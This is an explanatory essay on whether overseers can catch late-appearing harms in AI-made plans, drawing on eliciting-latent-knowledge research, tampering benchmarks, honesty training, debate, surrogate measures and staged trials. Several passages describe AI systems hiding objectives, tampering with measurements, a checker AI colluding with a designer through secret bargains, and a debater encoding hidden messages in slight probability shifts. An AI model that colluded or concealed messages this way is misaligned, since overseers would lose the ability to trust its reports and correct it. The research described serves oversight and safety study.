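The contest ran in January and February 2022. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. Most entries explored approaches the organisers had also considered, and the organisers found counterexamples to all the main families of proposals.

A counterexample here need only be conceivable, so it does not show that a method would fail on a real system. Christiano estimated a chance of about 50% that some method works in every case. Requiring a method to work in every conceivable case makes more sense when a system searches for plans that its reporter labels safe. If the reporter wrongly labels one in 100 harmful plans safe, a search through 1,000 harmful plans would find about ten that pass, so an error rate that sounds low may give little protection.

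### Tests on language models

Experiments have been more encouraging than the list of counterexamples. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, researchers trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. Probes, which are simple formulas that read an answer from a model's internal activity, usually recovered the correct answer even when the model gave a wrong one. This suggests that a model can keep a usable record of the truth while stating something else. But the researchers had planted the errors and knew the right answers, and a deliberately trained quirk may be easier to separate from the truth than concealment that develops on its own.

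*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents a closer equivalent of the vault. Measurement tampering means manipulating several measurements so that a result looks good when it is not. In one of the paper's four datasets, short programs add or remove objects in a list that starts with a diamond. Three measurements then test whether the diamond still seems to be there.

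The training data included 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements were always right. In another 20,000, which were untrusted, all three measurements looked good half the time, and a fifth of those good results were false. The task was to separate real successes from false ones without correct labels for the untrusted programs. Another dataset used stories about an AI system with a profit target. The AI sometimes plans to mislead an auditor who visits the bank's website, phones the bank and reads the accounts.

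The score was the probability that a detector would rate a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 50%. Roger and colleagues' methods beat simple alternatives on most of the datasets but did worse than a detector trained on the correct labels. The researchers wrote the tampering into the data themselves, so the study did not show whether the methods would catch a system that had learned to tamper. An overseer of physical plans would also need a trusted set, perhaps old plans whose effects people have since measured in several ways.

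*Split Personality Training (2026)* summarises several results from 2025 in which other researchers trained models to admit what they did wrong. OpenAI trained models to write a separate confession after each answer, and rewarded honesty in the confession independently of how good the answer was. The confessions missed few instances of misbehaviour. In self-report fine-tuning, models that learned to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also admitted to hidden objectives in tests designed to make them conceal these. That supports the hope that honesty learned on easy cases will carry over to hard ones, which the human simulator gives us reason to doubt.

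*Split Personality Training* proposes putting the honest reporter in an add-on that is inactive during the model's ordinary work, so developers can train it for honesty without changing that work. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training (2026)* proposes telling a model during training how capable its evaluator is, from weak to strong. After training, developers would ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would reward. This depends on the model generalizing beyond the best evaluator it encountered in training, and it could instead learn what a somewhat better but still fallible evaluator would accept.

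All these methods need cases with known answers at some stage, if only to measure how well they work. For harms that take decades to appear, an overseer has to rely on the planner being as honest as it is about harms that show up quickly. Asking the planner still takes little effort, and an admission that an engineer can check is useful whatever prompted it, though a denial is much weaker evidence.

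### When the checker takes the planner's side

If an overseer can't trust the planner's account, a second AI system might check the plan. Yudkowsky argues in point 35 that this stops working once the systems are intelligent enough to coordinate. He imagines one system that designs tiny machines and another that checks the designs, each with a secret goal. The designer could commit to sharing its eventual gains with any checker that lets the design through. The checker would stay silent if it could verify the commitment by reasoning about the designer's code. Yudkowsky says this verification is beyond human-level intelligence, so the argument concerns systems far more capable than people.

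Christiano rejected this view in his 2022 reply to the list. He argued that realistic schemes do not have to rely on the checker's goals, because developers can keep training and searching until they find a checker that raises convincing objections to other systems' plans. He added that Yudkowsky's argument holds only if the systems cooperate and nothing developers could select for would work as a check.

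Christiano's reply is persuasive where somebody can confirm an objection. A checker that ignores an overloaded beam loses its reward as soon as an engineer does the calculation. But training doesn't penalize a checker for saying nothing about native insects if nobody will count them for twenty years. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether a checker that learns to object to faults people can confirm will also object to faults they can't. The same uncertainty affects honesty training.

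An AI checker that misses the same harms as the human reviewer is a more immediate danger than one that has made a secret bargain, and the two look the same from outside because neither raises an objection. Suppose the reviewer and the checker each miss 10% of harmful plans. If their errors are independent, only 1% get past both, and the chance that at least one of 20 independent harmful variants gets through falls from 88% with the reviewer alone to 18%. If the checker misses exactly what the reviewer misses, the chance stays at 88%. An overseer can estimate the overlap by testing the checker on faults that human reviewers have missed.

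A debater can also pursue a hidden aim while telling the truth. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater proves that it is, but picks evidence that also suggests poor maintenance was to blame, although nobody had asked about the cause. The judge reaches the right verdict but also comes to blame poor maintenance, as the debater intended.

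Holland and colleagues study this in a version of doubly-efficient debate. At each of *T* steps the debater reports a probability, and it shifts every report slightly, by an amount *Δ*, in a direction that depends on the hidden message. As long as *Δ* is small, the debater's chance of winning hardly changes. The information it conveys grows at least in proportion to

*Δ*² × *T*,

until the whole message is out. By this measure, a debate four times as long can carry as much information with shifts half the size.

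They also propose a partial remedy that lets the opponent object if the reports have drifted in one direction over the last *W* rounds. The smallest shift this check is sure to catch is proportional to 1/√*W*, so a window four times as long catches shifts half the size, but it also gives the judge more work. A debater that shifts its reports by at least this minimum wins at most one time in 150, while an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time.

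This result is theoretical, with no supporting experiments. It measures how much information a transcript carries, and does not show that a judge would notice the hidden message or act on it. Omissions from the debate are a more practical concern for an overseer. A debate in 2000 about whether chloramine would bring Washington's by-products below the federal limit would have reached the right verdict, but a debater who knew about the lead could have won it without lying or mentioning the pipes.

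## Can late effects be measured early?

A new disinfectant can put lead in drinking water even if the planner's argument for it never mentions lead. An overseer who tries the plan on a small scale and measures the right thing may find a harm that nobody foresaw or that the planner concealed. This works only if the trial is cheap and some early sign tracks the late effect. So far, people have mostly tested AI-made plans whose results appear within hours or days.

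### How people check AI-made plans today

In 2025 the US Air Force ran experiments called DASH, in which software teams built AI tools to help plan air operations. In the second experiment, DASH-2, the tools matched aircraft and weapons to targets. According to a general cited in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Some of the AI plans were unworkable, with subtle errors such as failing to allow for the right sensor in particular weather.

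Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* gives the Air Force's official and more favorable account, in which the tools were about as accurate as people. In one case, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Two companies each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Reviewing 6,000 solutions at one minute each would take 100 hours, and if 70% were valid, 1,800 would be faulty.

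The third experiment, DASH-3, went much better. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made. The Air Force ran the experiment, judged the plans and announced the result itself. The scenario was simulated, and nobody carried out any of the plans. Staff added the weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Weather was one of the things that had caused problems for the tools in DASH-2.

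The test conditions also favoured the machines, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers gave people one hour to solve problems outside their normal training, under deliberate stress and with unfamiliar, unclassified data. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the briefing material for its software to read. The 97% is for the best of several tools, while the 48% is for the human planners in general. The tools handled one of the 13 steps needed to make an executable plan, and none was ready for real use. The 97% therefore shows that experts liked the plans on paper, as Si and colleagues' reviewers had liked the AI research ideas before anyone tried them.

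Laboratory biology gives better evidence because people carry out the plans. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 tried to improve a standard cloning method, which copies a piece of DNA by putting it into bacteria. It proposed eight to ten variations at a time. Scientists at the start-up Red Queen Bio ran them and returned the results, as Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) also describes. Each cycle took a day or two. The best combination produced 79 times as many correct clones from the same amount of DNA, and three repeat experiments supported the gain.

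The first round of results was less reliable than that figure suggests. The scientists measured each of 44 reactions only once, and when they retested the top eight, many showed smaller gains. Picking winners from single measurements tends to exaggerate their gains. If none of 44 protocols had any real effect but each measurement was typically off by 20%, the best would still look about 44% better than the standard method on average. Retesting took these scientists a few days, but a city retesting a fifteen-year result would have to wait another fifteen years.

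In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used AI models to write whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They selected 302 designs with computer filters, assembled 285 and put each into a laboratory strain of *E. coli*. Sixteen stopped the bacteria from growing, which the team could see within six hours. The other 94% failed despite passing the same filters, so the filters could not replace the laboratory test.

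The trial also revealed things the designs had not specified. King and colleagues wanted phages that would attack only the target strain. Six of the seven other strains they tested were unaffected, but 15 of the 16 phages stopped the growth of the seventh. So did the natural phage they had used as a template, which nobody had previously linked to that strain. Seven of the 16 working genomes had also picked up mutations while the team was making them, some of them essential, so what grew in the dish differed slightly from the written designs an overseer would have approved.

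Both projects worked with systems chosen to be safe. Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* notes that phages don't infect people and that the team left viral pathogens out of the training data. In both projects, the designers also measured the result they wanted quickly and didn't need to know what a plan would do over several years. If doctors used such phages widely, the bacteria in hospitals might change over a decade, which a six-hour test would not show.

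### Surrogate measures

A surrogate measure is a quantity that people can observe early and that stands in for a later outcome. Doctors use blood pressure this way for strokes. For a surrogate to be valid, it has to meet a strict condition, which *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) traces to work by Ross Prentice in 1989. Let *A* record whether someone was exposed to the plan, *S* the surrogate, *Y* the late outcome, and *X* whatever was known about the person beforehand. The condition is that

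*Y* is independent of *A*, given *S* and *X*.

If two people have the same surrogate reading and the same background, knowing which of them was exposed to the plan must not help predict the late outcome. Any effect of the plan on that outcome must come through the surrogate. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that there must also be no unmeasured factor that influences both the surrogate and the late outcome.

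One surrogate rarely captures everything a plan does, so Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and other economists proposed combining many early readings into a surrogate index. The index is the late outcome that older records would lead one to expect from those readings,

*μ*(*S*, *X*) = expected value of *Y*, given *S* and *X*.

If a trial assigns the plan at random, its estimated late effect is

(average of *μ* with the plan) − (average of *μ* without it).

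*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists one more assumption, called comparability. The relationship between early readings and late outcomes has to be the same in the trial as in the older records.

Suppose a city gives a new water treatment to a randomly chosen half of its districts and measures lead at the tap after three months. It wants to know how many children will later have high blood lead. The risks in the second column come from older records, and all the numbers are invented.

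| Lead at the tap | Risk of high blood lead | Homes with old treatment | Homes with new treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 80% | 50% |
| Medium | 3% | 15% | 30% |
| High | 10% | 5% | 20% |

The index averages 1.75% with the old treatment and 3.4% with the new one. From three months of readings, the city can therefore expect the new treatment to lead to about 165 more children with high blood lead in every 10,000. But suppose the new treatment also makes flakes of lead break off between samples, so that homes with low readings actually carry a 2% risk. The true average is then 3.9%, and the city could not detect the difference from the three-month readings.

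Online companies have tested surrogates more than anyone else, because the large ones run at least 10,000 experiments a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop with 26 experts, most of them from such companies. They agreed that an effect that is good in the short run is rarely bad in the long run. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared a surrogate index with actual revenue over 18 months and found that the two gave indistinguishable estimates from the second month on.

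Early measurements sometimes miss late effects. Facebook removed several quality filters, including one against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After one month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. At the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more or fewer advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

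These results are encouraging for plans that resemble earlier plans. A company can check its surrogate against its own past tests, and if the surrogate proves wrong, it can restore the old feed. Sigerson and colleagues note that learning good surrogates usually takes a large collection of long experiments, which few platforms have, and conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment. A water utility that changes its disinfectant once in a generation has no such collection, nor does a ministry that releases insects.

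### A surrogate that improved while patients died

The best-known failure of an early measure comes from medicine. After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. These patients are more likely to die suddenly, so a drug that suppressed the extra beats seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this.

The trial is unusually informative about surrogates because it compared survival only among patients in whom the surrogate had already responded to treatment. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors first gave 2,309 patients one or more of three drugs and checked whether the extra beats stopped. They stopped in 1,727 patients, and only those patients entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo.

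Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, turned out to kill people. The table gives the final counts from *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991), after an average of ten months of follow-up.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Not related to the heart | 3 | 5 |
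| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. A surrogate index built from the records of untreated patients would presumably have predicted fewer deaths, since untreated patients with fewer extra beats lived longer. The drugs must have affected survival in some way that the count of beats did not capture, and in 1991 nobody knew how.

More early signs might not have helped either, because the two groups had similar rates of fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks and other events that patients survived. An overseer who had added all of these to the index would still have had no warning. This is some evidence against the idea that a surrogate becomes safe once it includes enough measurements.

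The trial detected the harm because it counted deaths and had a placebo group. A doctor who gave the drugs to 20 patients could not have detected it, because one or two would be expected to die in ten months with the drugs and about one without them. The harm also appeared quickly. If the drugs had taken fifteen years to cause deaths, the same trial would have had favorable results at ten months.

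### Staged trials and reversible steps

An overseer who doubts a surrogate can limit how many people depend on it by running a staged trial. The overseer carries out the plan in one part of a system, compares that part with an unchanged part, and extends the plan only if the results are good. This brings the plan closer to the low-stakes setting that the safety case for debate assumes.

Each stage of a trial has to last long enough for the effect, or a trustworthy surrogate for it, to appear. If the effect appears in three months, a five-stage trial takes at least 15 months. If the effect takes 15 years and has no trustworthy surrogate, the same trial takes at least 75 years.

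Each stage also has to be large enough to include rare harms. Suppose a treatment does serious harm in one home in 2,000. A pilot in 1,000 homes has a 61% chance of including no harmed homes, but a city with 130,000 homes would have 65. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the pilot would need about 6,000 homes. If all the harm falls on the 23,000 homes with lead pipes, a pilot in about 1,060 of those homes would give the same chance, but the overseer would have to guess correctly beforehand that those homes are the ones at risk.

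A step can be reversible in that the overseer can stop the cause of harm or can undo the harm itself. A city can switch back to its old water supply within weeks, but that does not undo the harm to a child who has drunk lead for a year. A trial therefore needs a warning sign that appears before the damage becomes permanent, and someone who will act on it.

Some steps are reversible only for a while. A health service that moves its medicines into one warehouse can easily reopen a regional store the following month, while it still has the building and the staff, but not after it has sold the building. The service could keep the old stores stocked for the new warehouse's first year and sell the buildings only afterwards. It would save less money that year, but it could still go back to the old stores.

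### Falling back on a cautious baseline

A staged plan also needs a rule for when to retreat. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, May 2026) proposes an automatic rule called Calibrated Collective Oversight. It applies to a sequence of decisions, each with a cautious baseline such as doing nothing.

1. A capable AI system proposes several actions, *a*, and gives each a score for usefulness, *U*(*a*).
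2. Several weaker overseers score each action too. The penalty *Δ*(*a*) adds up how far each overseer's score for the action differs from its score for the baseline.
3. The rule picks the action with the highest *U*(*a*) − *λΔ*(*a*), where *λ* sets how cautious it is.
4. After the action, someone observes the loss *ℓ*, from 0 for no harm to 1. The rule then adds *η*(*ℓ* − *α*) to *λ*, where *α* is the average loss people will tolerate and *η* sets how fast the rule adjusts.

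Suppose a water planner offers a bold change with a usefulness of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.8, a modest change with 0.6 and 0.2, and the existing treatment with 0.3 and no penalty. If *λ* is 0.2, the bold change scores highest, with a total of 0.74. If a few bad results raise *λ* to 1, the modest change scores highest, with 0.4. If *λ* reaches 2, the city keeps its existing treatment.

The penalty counts every difference from the baseline, including those an overseer likes. If an overseer had known nothing about lead but scored chloramine as better for by-products, that score would have added to the penalty. The rule can therefore penalize an unfamiliar change even if no one knows what is wrong with it, but it will penalize an improvement just as heavily.

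Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over *n* decisions is at most

*α* + (*K* + *D* + 1) / *n*.

Here *D* is the longest delay, counted in decisions, before anyone observes a loss. *K* depends on how far *λ* has to rise before the rule always chooses the baseline. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, but the overseers must give every other action a different score from the baseline.

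The guarantee is much weaker for plans whose losses appear late. Suppose an authority makes 100 decisions a year and *K* is 10. If it sees each loss immediately, the average loss is guaranteed to be within one percentage point of the target after 1,100 decisions, or 11 years. If losses take fifteen years to appear, *D* is 1,500, and the same guarantee takes about 151,000 decisions, or roughly 1,500 years. This is a worst case, and the rule might do better in practice, but the formula alone does not justify relying on the rule for effects that arrive after fifteen years.

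Overman and Bayati tested the rule on 300 real software problems. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three solutions to each, with different amounts of effort. Half the time, on average, the researchers secretly told it to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each solution after seeing it alongside a few random files from the project. The quickest solution was the baseline. For comparison, the last column of the table shows how many problems would have been solved by a weighted random choice between the quickest and the most thorough solutions, with the same share of flaws.

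| Tolerated share of flaws | Actual share | Problems solved | Solved by a weighted coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always the baseline) | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The rule kept the share of flaws close to the target or below it, as the theorem predicts. But it solved only one or two more of the 300 problems than the coin would have, so most of the control seems to have come from the feedback and little from the overseers' judgement. Using the coin would require knowing the 55% rate in advance, though, while the rule adjusts without it.

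The second test used text adventure games in which people had marked the unethical actions. In one game, with a 10% target, the agent committed violations 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.5% without oversight, and earned an average reward of 49 instead of 54. In both tests the researchers could tell immediately whether an action was harmful, because they had planted the flaws in the first test and the unethical actions were already marked in the second.

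Overman and Bayati acknowledge that true losses are often observed late, rarely or through a fallible judge. They also say that their rule suits long-run averages better than extremely rare catastrophes, and that it assumes a harmless baseline. Washington had no harmless baseline, because going back to chlorine would have raised by-products again. EPA's *Changes in Lead Levels during Annual Switch to Free Chlorine* estimates that the earlier switch away from chlorine had cut by-products by 47% on average. Doing nothing is often harmful too, and a rule that assumes it is harmless will lead to inaction too often.

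### Where small trials mislead

Some harms begin only past a threshold. Suppose a river carries 8 milligrams of oxygen per litre, its fish die below 5, and each new factory's waste uses up 0.5. Six factories leave the river at exactly 5. An overseer who approved them one by one and counted dead fish after each would have seen six successes before the seventh killed the fish. A cautious rule updated only on observed losses would have allowed more risk after each of those six. Measuring oxygen would have revealed the decline by the second factory. A staged trial can work despite a threshold if the surrogate changes steadily before the harm begins, but someone has to know which quantity to measure.

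Organisms that spread by themselves can turn a small trial into a large one. If a ministry releases 1,000 wasps in one valley and their number grows tenfold each year, there will be a million after three years, and some will probably have left the valley. By the time anyone counts fewer native insects, the ministry cannot restore the earlier conditions. It could first release wasps that cannot reproduce, which would show what the wasps attack in their first season but not what their descendants might attack later. The phage experiments avoided the problem by staying in the laboratory, but for the same reason they provide little evidence about the effects of a release.

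Other effects appear only when a plan reaches full scale. Suppose the health service closes its regional medicine stores one region at a time. During the first trial, a flood cuts off the new warehouse, and the hospitals borrow from neighbouring regions that still have stores. The trial looks like a success because the hospitals coped with the flood. But each later stage closes another region's stores, until there is nobody left to borrow from. Each stage's success depends on the plan being incomplete, so even a long run of good results would not justify the final step. The overseer could test that step by forbidding hospitals in the trial region to borrow, but would first have to notice that borrowing was protecting them.

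### What early monitoring would have shown in Washington

None of these three problems seems to have applied to the change of disinfectant in Washington. Lead came from each home's own pipe, did not spread to other cities, and would have risen in a small district much as it rose in the whole city. The change was therefore a good candidate for a staged trial. The authorities did stage the remedy, a corrosion inhibitor called orthophosphate, which according to EPA they added to part of the system from 1 June 2004 and to all of it from 23 August. Nobody had introduced chloramine in stages, though supplying one district with a different disinfectant might have been harder than adding a corrosion inhibitor there.

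The by-product readings, like the extra heartbeats, measured one danger but missed another. Lead in the tap water was a much better early sign. Its link to children's health was already well established elsewhere, so the city did not have to wait for blood tests. Testing for lead would also have taken less foresight than judging the plan on paper, because someone only had to suspect that changing the water's chemistry might affect lead levels.

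A modest number of samples could have revealed the lead. In EPA's corrected figures for the monitoring period ending in June 2001, about 17% of the sampled homes were over the limit. If that was the true rate, one round of 50 samples had an 87% chance of showing a breach, and two rounds had a 98% chance. Testing every three months instead of once a year would therefore probably have revealed the problem during 2001, if the overseer saw all the results. Despite EPA's correction, DC Water's *EPA Lead and Copper Monitoring Results* states that lead was below the limit from 1994 to 2001.

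Finding the cause could have been quick too. WASA took 20 to 30 samples in each of seven homes before and during the return to chlorine in April 2004. Lead was up to ten times lower under chlorine, though EPA warned against drawing firm conclusions from so few homes. EPA describes this switch as annual, so if the Aqueduct also made it in the spring of 2001, similar samples from a few homes could have pointed to the disinfectant three years earlier.

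Even with an earlier alarm, treatment would have taken time. EPA (2004) records that Edwards began investigating the problem in the spring of 2003, and orthophosphate reached the whole city about 16 months later. If the same work had started in the spring of 2001, the treatment might have arrived in the late summer of 2002. People would still have been exposed for the first two years, but they would have been spared about two years of exposure after that.

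The engineers would have had to test old pipe before the switch to protect residents from the start. EPA's *IOCCT Review* (2007) reports that WASA did not begin its pipe-loop experiments until early 2004. The loops gave slightly lower lead readings than real homes, because water in a laboratory is more stable than water in a city. They would still have been useful in 2000, since the rise in lead was large. Electrical tests are faster but less dependable, and McFadden and Boyd advise that they may need more research before utilities can rely on them to predict the release of metals.

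EPA now recommends that utilities study corrosion before introducing chloramine and add a chemical such as orthophosphate to coat the pipes. *Keeping lead out of drinking water when switching disinfectants* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2020) reports research in which adding orthophosphate before the switch prevented lead contamination in certain situations. It also reports that many cities delayed switching because of what happened in Washington, D.C., so their residents missed out on the reduction in disinfection by-products.
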